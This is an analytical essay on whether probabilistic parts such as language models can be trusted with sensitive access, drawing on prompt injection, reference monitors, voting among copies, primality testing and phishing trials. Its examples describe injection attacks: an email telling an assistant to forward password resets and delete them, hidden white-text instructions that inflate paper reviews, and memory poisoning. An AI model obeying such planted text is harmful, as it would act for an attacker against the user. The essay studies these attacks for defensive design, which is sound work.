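# Are stochastic components compatible with secure system design?

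## The claim, its three versions and the terms it needs

A stochastic, or probabilistic, component is a part of a system that gives the right answer only with some probability. Examples include spam filters, fingerprint readers, banks' fraud-detection models, the language models behind AI assistants, and human beings. Some security engineers hold that nobody should ever trust such a component with sensitive access, meaning the power to read secrets, move money, change records or grant such powers to others. The argument has intensified since companies began connecting language models to mailboxes, databases and payment systems.

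Suppose an assistant can read a user's email and send money. A plumber emails an invoice, and the user types "pay the plumber". The assistant finds the invoice, copies the amount and the account number, and makes the transfer. A large language model (LLM), a program that continues whatever text it receives, reads the email and decides what to do. If it pays an invoice that it should have stopped, engineers call the mistake a false accept. If it holds back one that it should have paid, they call it a false reject. A false accept is more serious because it can empty the user's account, whereas after a false reject the user has to apologize to the plumber.

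The assistant also reads mail from attackers, since anyone who learns the user's address can write to it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives the example of an email that claims a man has told his assistant to forward his password-reset messages to a stranger and then delete them. An attacker could use the same trick to request a transfer from an assistant with a bank connection. This is called prompt injection, and it means placing text in material that a language model reads in order to make the model act for the attacker. It works because the application combines its developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the email into one sequence, and the model cannot reliably tell who wrote which part. Willison and others coined the name independently in the summer of 2022, according to *The Economist*, as quoted by Willison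 (2025). In an early case that was merely embarrassing, the delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers found that it would swear on command.

An attacker can steal private data when an assistant combines three things, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Even a tool that loads an image from a web address can send stolen text to whoever runs that address, and so can a link that the user clicks. The payment assistant has all three, since the mailbox holds both the user's secrets and strangers' messages, and the assistant can send mail. A thief who wants money instead of data needs only the untrusted content and the payment tool.

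An adaptive attacker studies the defence, chooses the input and tries again after each failure. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, therefore means little unless the tester also states how many tries the attacker had.

A component's containment is everything around it that limits the harm its errors can do. The bank might cap the assistant's transfers at £200 a month. That cap is a loss ceiling, the most that can be lost through the component, however often it errs. The user might also keep a list of approved payees and have a program between the model and the bank block payments to anyone else. Such a program is a reference monitor, a small mechanism outside the untrusted component that checks every sensitive action against fixed rules. The line between approved and unapproved accounts is then a security boundary, which an attacker must be unable to cross, whatever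 input they supply.

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Without the monitor, this set includes the language model. Adding the monitor takes the model out of the set, at least for payments to strangers, and puts in the monitor and the list of payees. Instead of the monitor, a builder might add a second language model to check the decisions of the one that reads the mail. But if both read the same email, the same hidden sentence may fool both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

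### What "stochastic" runs together

People who call the assistant stochastic may mean that its output varies from run to run, that its output is wrong on some inputs, or that an attacker can steer its output. A system can have one of these properties without another. For example, a thermometer that always reads two degrees high is always wrong, but its error never varies. Language models allow a fairly clean test of the difference because their operators can turn off most of the randomness.

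The randomness enters at a late step. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score $z_i$ for each token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. The number $T$ is the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service agent with four possible next moves: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. The model scores them 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order about 64% of the time, escalates 20%, asks for clarification 14% and denies the request 2%. So on the same input, more than one run in three does something other than the highest-scoring move. That move's probability rises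 to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs usually implement "temperature zero" by always picking the highest-scoring token.

Even then, some variation remains in practice. A company that serves a model to many customers processes their requests in batches. The size of the batch can change how the hardware groups its sums, and because computers round at each step, the tokens' scores differ very slightly. When two tokens nearly tie, that difference is enough to swap them, and everything the model writes afterwards may change. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified varying load as the main reason that nearly all hosted models give inconsistent answers, as Willison (2025) reported, and it released code that made one model run deterministically. The results of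 an agent, meaning a model that takes actions through tools, can also vary because databases change and services time out. Hydari and Iqbal therefore advise taking "temperature zero" to mean only that the software has stopped drawing tokens at random.

A deterministic program can still give wrong answers. If the model gives its highest score to a false statement, the program will print that statement every time. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured how often models fabricate answers. Roig, of Kamiwaza AI, generated documents from a database of known facts and asked 35 models questions about them. Some questions had no answer in the documents, so any specific reply was a fabrication. At temperature zero, with about 32,000 tokens of context, fabrication rates ranged from roughly 2% to 29% among the seven models Roig compared on two makes of chip. Temperature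 zero gave the best overall accuracy in only about 60% of cases, and for most models a higher temperature reduced fabrication. A smaller test in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) also suggests that temperature zero does little to improve answers. Four models answered 1,094 questions at temperatures of 0 and 1, and the share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points.

Removing randomness does not stop attackers from steering a model either. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, hid instructions in white text inside scientific papers and had AI models review them. One model, DeepSeek-Chat, gave clean papers an average of 7.06 out of 10. With the hidden text, its average over 50 papers rose to 10.00 at temperature zero and 9.92 at temperature 0.9. The researchers concluded that the attack exploits the model's compliance with instructions and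 does not depend on chance. In *From Storage to Steering* (2026), attacks that planted malicious entries in agents' memory succeeded 97% to 100% of the time at temperature zero and every time at higher settings. Determinism may even help the attacker, because a message that works once against a perfectly repeatable assistant will work again whenever the rest of the input is the same.

Setting the temperature to zero thus removes most of the variation but leaves the errors and the steering unchanged. Writers on the subject do not always distinguish these three properties, and some cite random sampling as a reason to distrust language models. The disagreement over sensitive access is mostly about errors and steering, especially steering.

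### The strong, middle and weak versions

The claim that stochastic components and secure design do not mix also comes in more than one strength.

Under the strong version, no probabilistic component may have sensitive access. The payment assistant would lose its access to both the bank and the mailbox, since a mailbox contains many secrets. It could still answer questions about public web pages.

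Under the middle version, no probabilistic component may serve as the security boundary. The assistant may read the mail and propose payments, but something other than a probabilistic component must decide which payments go through. A reference monitor that enforces the list of approved payees would meet this requirement.

Under the weak version, no probabilistic component may be the only safeguard. A builder could satisfy it by training the model to ignore instructions in emails, adding a filter that scans incoming mail, and relying on the bank's fraud model to catch what gets through. All three safeguards are probabilistic, so the design would fail the middle version if it had no others. How much better the three are together than the best one alone depends on how often the same email defeats them all, which is a common-cause failure.

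### Who holds which

The clearest public clash took place on 26 September 2025, when Willison quoted and answered an article in *The Economist* on how to stop the lethal trifecta. The article compared AI engineers unfavourably with the engineers of Victorian England, who could not be sure of their iron, which was often below standard, and so overbuilt their structures and added redundancy. Programmers, by contrast, learn to see a security hole as an error to be fixed, so they often act as though more training data and cleverer instructions to the model would solve the problem. The article recommended thinking in tolerances and redundancy instead. That is close to the weak version, in which no single part is reliable and safety comes from having more than the load requires.

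Willison mostly agreed that building on language models resembles physical engineering, except on security. "In application security, 99% is a failing grade," he wrote, because an adversary will find the attack that gets through the remaining 1%. An attacker deliberately looks for the weakest point, which is not a risk with defective iron. He had made the same complaint in June 2025 about vendors who claim their filters catch 95% of attacks.

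In *100 percent*, Willison rejects the obvious reply that no security measure works every time. He compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A programmer may forget to use them somewhere, but someone can report and correct that mistake, and the protection is then complete again. Willison thinks it reasonable to want a fix for prompt injection that works equally well when developers apply it correctly.

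Without such a fix, Willison advises removing one part of the trifecta, usually the ability to communicate with the outside. This amounts to the strong version with a condition attached, since he objects to a language model reading private data only when it also reads strangers' text and can communicate with the outside. He argues that any malicious text in the input taints the whole output, and that the designer should assume whoever wrote that text controls every tool the model can use. He approvingly quotes a 2025 paper on design patterns by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who hold that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action.

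Willison has since changed his view of how likely an injection is to succeed, but not his advice. In June 2026 he discussed a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to try to extract a secret from an AI assistant by emailing it (Willison, 2026). Nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts. Willison took this as a sign that the AI companies' training now makes such attacks much harder. He still would not recommend deploying an assistant where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker could succeed where those 6,000 attempts failed.

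Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject, published a related argument, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, on 8 December 2025. David C, its technical director for platforms research, thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection misleads people into expecting an equally complete cure. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such separation to enforce. David C prefers the older idea of a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The payment assistant is such a deputy because it may spend the user's money and the sender of an email may not. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently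 confusable", and the risk can be reduced but not removed.

David C tells designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call, and to ask whether the remaining risk to the system's security is acceptable. If it is not, a language model may be the wrong choice. So the NCSC post contains something like the strong version for some systems and a more permissive rule for the rest, with a preference for safeguards that do not rely on a language model.

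Bhattarai and Vu state the middle version most plainly in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (February 2026), where they write that "probabilistic compliance is not security". They would still let language models do sensitive work, in this case in scientific laboratories that use agents with access to unpublished data. The model would propose actions from a fixed list, and a reference monitor that contains no language model would allow or deny each one. A persuasive email could then change what the model proposes but not what the monitor permits. They also object to "guardian" models that screen the text going into or out of another model, because a guardian that reads the attacker's words can be persuaded too.

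Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorization security, which means that forbidden actions do not happen, from overall safety, which would also cover harm done through permitted actions. The monitor on the payment assistant would stop a transfer to a stranger, but it would not detect that the assistant had paid the plumber twice unless someone had written a rule about that.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering the trusted computing base, which in today's agents includes the language model. It compares this with relying on a no-execute bit that works only with some probability. The no-execute bit is a hardware feature that marks regions of memory whose contents the processor must never run as a program. A reference monitor that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests leaves 1% for an attacker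 to exploit. Engineers can prove that some conventional programs will always apply a policy correctly, but no one can prove this for a language model.

Yet the same paper also contains the weak version, that hardening one component is valuable but rarely enough by itself. It allows a role for training, fixed checks and human approval together, but calls building provable defences on a probabilistic trusted computing base "challenging—perhaps impossible".

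## What mathematics allows and forbids

Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on probabilistic parts. Mathematicians solved an easier version of this problem, without attackers, in the 1950s. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures 1952, published 1956), John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable computer from components that sometimes fail, as the vacuum tubes of the time did.

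### Voting among unreliable copies

When a computation passes through many components in a row, their errors accumulate. In an example from Bhattarai and Vu, if each AI agent in a chain is right 94.3% of the time, a chain of $n$ agents is right throughout only $0.943^n$ of the time, which is less than half for twelve agents. Von Neumann's remedy was to feed the same input to three copies of a machine and accept the answer that at least two give.

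Suppose each copy errs with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, meaning that learning of one copy's error does not change the chance that another has erred. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies err or if all three do. There are three ways to choose the two copies that err, each with probability $p^2(1-p)$, and all three err with probability $p^3$. The chance of a wrong majority is therefore

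$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

When $p$ is 1%, this comes to 0.0003 − 0.000002, or about 0.03%. Voting helps much less when the copies are unreliable. Three copies that each err 40% of the time still produce a wrong majority 35% of the time.

Something has to count the votes, and von Neumann allowed for errors there too. If the counter errs with probability $\varepsilon$, the final answer is wrong with probability

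$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3p^2-2p^3)$$

If the vote counter errs 1% of the time, as each copy does, the result is wrong about 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than a single copy without a vote. A machine with a single output can never be more reliable than the component that produces that output. So if language models vote on whether to pay an invoice, the program that counts the votes stays in the trusted computing base, however many models vote. A conventional program can do this counting very reliably.

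Von Neumann avoided this limit by replacing every wire, including the output, with a bundle of wires. He read a bundle as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carried a signal and as "no" if at most 7% did. For components that err 0.5% of the time, he calculated that the probability of a malfunction is 2.7% with 1,000 wires per bundle and less than one in a billion with 10,000. If the components err more than about 1.07% of the time, however, the probability of a malfunction in this design stays above a fixed level, however large the bundles are. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, and von Neumann called the technique impractical for the technology of the day.

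These results depend on errors that are independent and occur at a constant rate. Von Neumann called the constant rate "unrealistic", and he shuffled the wires between stages to keep their errors from becoming correlated. Without independence, his general formula guarantees only that the vote's error probability is at most the sum of the copies' error probabilities. For three copies that each err 1% of the time and a perfect counter, that limit is 3%, compared with 0.03% if the errors are independent. An attacker makes independence even less realistic, because an email written to fool one copy of a model goes to all three. If the copies are identical and run at temperature zero, they will nearly always give the same answer, so the vote adds almost no protection.

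### Guarantees that hold for every input

Randomness does not by itself make a system insecure, and cryptography depends on it. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 random zeros and ones, so there are $2^{128}$ possible keys, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Engineers accept the risk that an attacker will guess the key, because an attacker who tried a billion billion keys per second for a billion years would have roughly one chance in 10,000 of finding it.

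Cryptographic software also contains a probabilistic component that works much like a filter. Many encryption methods need large prime numbers. Proving that a number is prime tends to be slow, so most software uses the Miller–Rabin test, which is fast but can mistake a composite number (one with smaller factors) for a prime. To test an odd number $n$, the software writes $n-1$ as $2^e d$, where $d$ is odd, and picks a base $a$ smaller than $n$. It then computes $a^d$ and squares the result repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. If $n$ is prime, either $a^d$ leaves a remainder of 1, or one of $a^d, a^{2d}, \ldots, a^{2^{e-1}d}$ leaves a remainder of $n-1$. If neither happens, $n$ is certainly composite, so the test never falsely rejects a prime. If either happens, $n$ is only probably prime, because the test falsely accepts some composites with some bases.

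Every odd composite number except 9 passes the Miller–Rabin primality test for at most a quarter of the possible bases. Software that runs $t$ rounds with fresh random bases therefore accepts a composite with probability at most $(1/4)^t$. Forty rounds lower this bound to $2^{-80}$, less than one in a trillion trillion.

A small example shows why the bases have to be unpredictable. The number 91 is 7 × 13, but it passes the test with 18 of its 90 possible bases, including base 10 but not base 2. If an attacker knows that the software will use base 10, they can send 91 and be certain it will pass. If the software picks a base at random after receiving the number, 91 passes only 20% of the time, and no other composite has more than a 25% chance. This bound holds for every input, however often bad numbers turn up, because the probability comes entirely from the software's own random choice.

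*Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) identifies several libraries that break this condition. GNU GMP, a widely used arithmetic library, restarted its random number generator from the same state for each test, so its bases depended only on the number under test. The paper gives a 1,024-bit composite that always passes with up to 15 rounds, the recommended minimum. Cryptlib, LibTomCrypt, WolfSSL and JavaScript Big Number drew their bases at random, but from a fixed list of primes. For these libraries, the paper gives composites that pass with every base on the list, so extra rounds would not help.

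OpenSSL, the most widely used of the libraries, had a different problem. Its bases were unpredictable, but it chose the number of rounds using an estimate for random numbers. Large composites that pass with many bases are rare, so a large random number that passes even two rounds is almost certainly prime. OpenSSL therefore ran only two rounds on 2,048-bit numbers and advertised an error rate below $2^{-80}$. An attacker can look for the rare composites, such as numbers of the form $(2x+1)(4x+1)$ where $x$ is odd and both factors are prime. (The number 91 is the case $x = 3$.) Large numbers of this kind pass with almost a quarter of all bases, so they passed OpenSSL's two rounds with a probability of about 1/16. This is within the theorem's bound of $(1/4)^2$, but the advertised figure was an average over random numbers and did not apply to numbers chosen by an attacker.

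These errors could have exposed private messages. In a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two computers use a large prime to agree on a secret key, and one of them may supply the prime. Albrecht and colleagues constructed malicious values that passed the checks in two other libraries, Bouncy Castle and Botan, and would let an eavesdropper recover the key. OpenSSL's key exchange was not vulnerable to this attack because it also requires $(p-1)/2$ to be prime, and the researchers had no way to fake both primes at once. Several libraries then changed their tests. WolfSSL adopted pseudorandom bases, and Bouncy Castle replaced its check with a list of approved values. Massimo and Paterson, in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, later designed a test whose guarantee covers all inputs. It takes only the number to be tested, so programmers don't have to choose the number of rounds.

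The difference between the two kinds of guarantee is easy to state formally. Let $\text{err}(x)$ be the probability, over the component's own random choices, that it errs on input $x$. A bound for every input limits the worst case:

$$\max_x \text{err}(x) \le \delta$$

An average error rate weights each input by $D(x)$, its share of ordinary traffic:

$$\sum_x D(x)\,\text{err}(x)$$

Attackers choose $x$, so $D(x)$ doesn't affect their chances. For example, a deterministic spam filter might miss 1% of ordinary spam. Its error probability on any one email is either 0 or 1, so an attacker who finds an email that it misses can use that email every time. A filter that scores 99% in testing can therefore fail every time under attack. The same problem applies to almost every accuracy figure for a language model, because testers measure accuracy on a sample of inputs.

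### How retries add up

Even with a bound for every input, the attacker can try again. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $n$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, and at least one succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

At $p$ = 1%, 69 tries give the attacker even odds, and 459 tries give a 99% chance.

| Chance of success per try | Tries needed for even odds |
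|---|---|
| 1/16 (a chosen composite against OpenSSL's two rounds) | 11 |
| 5% | 14 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 0.05% | 1,386 |
| $2^{-80}$ | about $8 \times 10^{23}$ |

Albrecht and colleagues warn that if an application silently rejects a bad number and waits for another, an attacker can keep sending numbers until one gets through. Bhattarai and Vu likewise are not reassured by an attack success rate of 5% when one success can expose a password. An email costs almost nothing to send, so anyone can make fourteen tries, but no attacker can make $10^{23}$ tries by email. Security therefore depends on how large $p$ is compared with the number of tries an attacker can make, and a designer can work on either. Phones, for instance, stop accepting fingerprints after a few failures. But a limit on tries per user does little against an attacker with many targets. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, sending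 it once to each of 10,000 users will work on about 100 of them.

An attacker's attempts may not be independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Sending the same email again to a deterministic filter gains the attacker nothing. But an adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so the hundredth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than the first. In Fernando Irarrázaval's public challenge, 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an email assistant. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, this result would put that chance below 0.05% with 95% confidence. But this is an average over the people who happened to take part and the emails they wrote, so it puts no limit on a more skilled attacker's chance.

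### Safeguards that fail together

A builder who cannot make one filter good enough can install several and block any email that at least one of them flags. If three filters each miss 1% of attacks and their misses are independent, all three miss a given attack with probability $0.01^3$, or one in a million. But more filters also block more legitimate mail. If each wrongly blocks 1% of it, the three together block almost 3%.

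Software engineers once hoped for similar gains from "N-version programming", in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote among the versions. They assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. The best-known test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In their experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether a simplified missile-defence system should launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another and accepted only programs that passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

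Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that about a fifth of all failures occurred on an input where another program failed too.

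The students had made the same mistakes. For example, the program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. It can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, but the angle may be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and all the shared faults that the researchers had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people go wrong in the same places. They cautioned that their result covered only one small program. It showed that a voting system may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that voting is useless.

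Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the agent or the language did not solve the problem. Many programs contained the same geometrical error. To find the smallest circle around three points, they computed the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

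Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs, but the groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. Voting eliminated the unusual mistakes, including most of those by one program that failed 10,469 times, but it could not remove a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

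Engineers can put this into the filter calculation by splitting each filter's misses into a shared part and a separate part. Suppose a tenth of each filter's 1% comes from a cause that defeats all three filters at once. The chance that all three miss an attack is then

$$0.001 + 0.009^3 \approx 0.001$$

The joint miss rate is then about one in a thousand, a thousand times higher than the one in a million under independence. Adding a fourth filter with the same weakness would barely change the figure, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Even if only a hundredth of the misses had a shared cause, the joint rate would be about one in ten thousand. These figures describe an average attack, but an attacker who discovers the shared cause will use it every time.

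Testing cannot easily rule out a shared cause. To confirm that three filters jointly miss no more than one attack in a million, a tester would need to run about three million attacks like those real attackers send, without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that at very high levels of reliability, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently, and that the intuitive arguments for this assumption are too weak for engineers to take it as given.

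Language models appear to share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that models may not become more diverse as they improve. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that, among models used to judge the output of other models, those from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same company.

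Shared errors can even make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to give the same wrong answer. All three studies concern ordinary errors, and none tested whether the same malicious email defeats several models. Still, they give a builder little reason to assume that models fail independently.

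### Three reasons against a probabilistic trusted computing base

Besides the lack of a proof and the 1% of requests that a 99% reliable monitor gets wrong, Christodorescu and colleagues cite language models' vulnerability to search as a reason to keep them out of the trusted computing base. The models represent text as points in a continuous space, so a small change to an email can shift the output slightly. An attacker can test many changes, keep those that help, and arrive at a message that looks harmless but causes a violation.

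The remaining 1% does not by itself rule out using a language model. A single round of the Miller–Rabin primality test can pass a composite number up to 25% of the time, and programmers reduce this error by running more rounds. That works because the rounds are independent and the 25% limit holds for every composite. A language model's repeated answers are not independent, and its 1% is an average over test inputs, so a builder who asks it twelve times and allows a payment only if it approves every time cannot assume the error falls to one in a trillion trillion. Vulnerability to search is the more serious objection because it gives attackers a practical way to find worst-case inputs.

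Cryptographers often rely on things that nobody has proved, so the absence of a proof does not settle the matter either. Albrecht and colleagues themselves recommend the Baillie–PSW test, which combines one round of Miller–Rabin with a second kind of primality test. No one has found a composite number that passes it, but no one has proved that none exists, and the mathematician Carl Pomerance has argued that there are probably infinitely many. Cryptographers trust the test because determined searches for a counterexample have failed. Language models do not have a similar record of withstanding attack. Christodorescu and colleagues describe 11 real attacks on AI agents and warn that defences which rely on the model to recognise malicious instructions can fail when attackers adapt.

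Another objection is that a language model may give different answers to the same prompt because of random sampling. This is a weak argument. The Miller–Rabin test also varies from run to run, and that variation protects it. GNU GMP's test was vulnerable because it ran the same way every time.

They advise checking the model's decisions against deterministic information from outside the model. Their example is SkillFence, which corrects a voice assistant's misunderstandings by looking at the user's browsing history and installed apps. An attacker who can confuse the assistant with a similar-sounding name would then also have to change those records.

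### Theorem 3.3 and its proof

Bhattarai and Vu go further and present an impossibility theorem. They first define "command–data separation", which requires a trusted part of the system to label every input as a command or data. The label must depend on the input's source, not its apparent meaning. The system must be able to check the label before acting, and no input labelled "data" may trigger an operation reserved for commands. Databases with parameterised queries meet this standard.

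Bhattarai and Vu's Theorem 3.3 is about systems that do not work this way. It assumes that the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted content in one stream of tokens, and that the system identifies commands using only the tokens' content and the model's own computation. They conclude that any learned method of telling commands from data is then forgeable, meaning that an attacker could write text that the model would treat as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability". They extend this to filters and guardian models that read the same stream.

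Bhattarai and Vu only sketch the proof. They argue that a system that infers the difference between commands and data from content relies on a rule of thumb about text that the attacker controls. Such rules are "forgeable by construction", since an attacker can imitate a system message, add misleading phrasing, or search for a string that crosses the model's learned boundary. They conclude that no learned boundary can be unforgeable, because the attacker and the classifier work with the same material. They claim only that training cannot provide a deterministic guarantee, and do not predict that every system will be compromised.

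The phrase "non-zero probability" makes the theorem much weaker than it sounds. When software samples from a language model at a temperature above zero, every token has a positive probability unless the software discards the unlikely ones. The payment assistant therefore has some chance of sending money to a thief after reading an innocent email. If the command takes 30 tokens and each has a one-in-a-million chance, the probability of the whole command is $10^{-180}$, far smaller than the chance of guessing a 128-bit key. The theorem applies equally to this case and to a model that obeys every second malicious email.

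By the same standard, cryptography would not be secure either, because an attacker always has a non-zero chance of guessing the key. The standard also creates a difficulty for Bhattarai and Vu's own proposal, in which a trusted component attaches an "unforgeable" tag to each input to record its origin. If the tag is a cryptographic signature, an attacker has a tiny chance of guessing it. Cryptographers avoid this problem by calling a signature unforgeable when no attacker with realistic resources has more than a negligible chance of forging it. A useful version of Theorem 3.3 would have to show that an attacker's chance of success against a language model is not negligible.

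The theorem would be stronger at temperature zero, where the model's response to a given email is fixed apart from small hardware effects. A non-zero probability of success would then mean that some email works essentially every time. But the proof sketch does not show that such an email exists, because it assumes that rules based on content are forgeable by construction, which is what the theorem was supposed to establish.

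Some content-based rules cannot be forged in practice. A classifier that labels everything as data never mistakes an attacker's text for a command, but it is useless because it also ignores the user. A more useful classifier accepts a command only if it begins with a secret 128-bit password. It looks only at content, yet an attacker who does not know the password has to guess it. A real language model that had learned this rule might reveal the password or make an exception for a persuasive email. Experiments are needed to establish whether trained models fail in these ways.

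A stricter assumption does give a valid proof. Suppose the attacker can make the model receive exactly the same token stream it would receive if the user had typed the command. Any rule that depends only on the stream must treat the two cases alike, so the model either obeys the attacker or ignores the user. This argument involves no probabilities, and better training cannot change its conclusion.

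Whether Theorem 3.3 applies depends on how the application builds the stream. Bhattarai and Vu point out that the markers separating system messages from user messages are tokens, which an attacker can include in an email. But an application can reserve certain tokens for its own use and remove them from incoming mail. The attacker then can't reproduce the user's stream exactly, and the model receives reliable information about who wrote what. The model may still follow instructions clearly marked as part of a stranger's email, because only its training leads it to respect the markers. Theorem 3.3 does not show that training must fail to prevent this, and nobody has shown that training succeeds for every possible email.

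Bhattarai and Vu's Theorem 4.1, which concerns a gate outside the model, is better supported. If programmers implement the gate correctly and every action has to pass through it, the gate will block any action its rules forbid, whatever the model outputs.

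## Trials with human operators

Employees are components that nobody can prove correct, yet employers already give them sensitive access. Clerks issue refunds, accountants pay suppliers and nurses read medical records, though any of them may believe a lie. Under the strong version of the claim, none of them should be allowed to do this work. Much of the evidence on how often employees believe lies comes from phishing tests. In phishing, an attacker sends a message to trick the reader into giving away a password or running malicious software. Many employers send harmless imitations to their own staff and record who clicks.

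### How often staff click

In one of the largest trials, UC San Diego Health, an American healthcare provider, sent eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees in 2023. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The click rate depended heavily on which of ten emails was used: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a warning about a suspended Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked on a notice about vacation policy. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of employees avoided the first seven emails and then clicked on the eighth.

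*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found lower rates over a longer period. The study took place at a company with more than 56,000 employees that operates in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight test emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees, who clicked on 5.7% of the emails. About 32% of the employees clicked at least once, and 25% took at least one "dangerous action", such as entering a password on the fake page or enabling macros (small programs inside a document). But two thirds of the employees saw a warning above each test email. Those who saw no warning clicked on about 10% of their emails, not far below the San Diego average of roughly 13%.

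These figures roughly follow the formula for retries. If every email had the same independent 13% chance of fooling every employee, eight emails would catch about two thirds of the staff. The San Diego figure was 56%, probably because some people click repeatedly and others hardly ever do. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in the records of 17 campaigns that a large university ran between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of the gap came from lasting differences between people rather than from any effect of the earlier click.

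An attacker who only wants to get into an organisation needs just one employee, any employee, to click. Even at 1.8%, the lowest click rate in San Diego, an email sent to 38 people has even odds of getting at least one click, if they decide independently. A large organisation therefore cannot rely on staff vigilance as a security boundary.

### How little training helps

UC San Diego Health randomly divided its employees into five groups of about 3,950 and sent them simulated phishing emails. Employees who clicked the link saw an error page if they were in the control group, and one of four kinds of training page if they were in the other groups. Some training pages gave general advice and others explained the email that had just fooled the reader. Some were plain text and others asked questions. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group.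 Click rates for the weakest and strongest emails differed by 29 percentage points, so an attacker gains far more from writing a better email than an employer gains from training.

Ho and colleagues also found that employees who had just finished the mandatory annual cybersecurity course clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before.

One reason may be that few people read the training pages. More than half of the visits lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of later clicking than those who received one but did not complete it. But they chose to complete it, so they may already have been more careful.

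At the company Lain and colleagues studied, training seems to have made matters worse. Employees sent to a training page after a mistake clicked 3,593 times in all, compared with 3,087 for an equally large group without training, and they took 27% more dangerous actions. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Perhaps they thought the company was protecting them, but only 151 people completed the survey. Reading the page was also optional, so the result does not show that compulsory training would fail.

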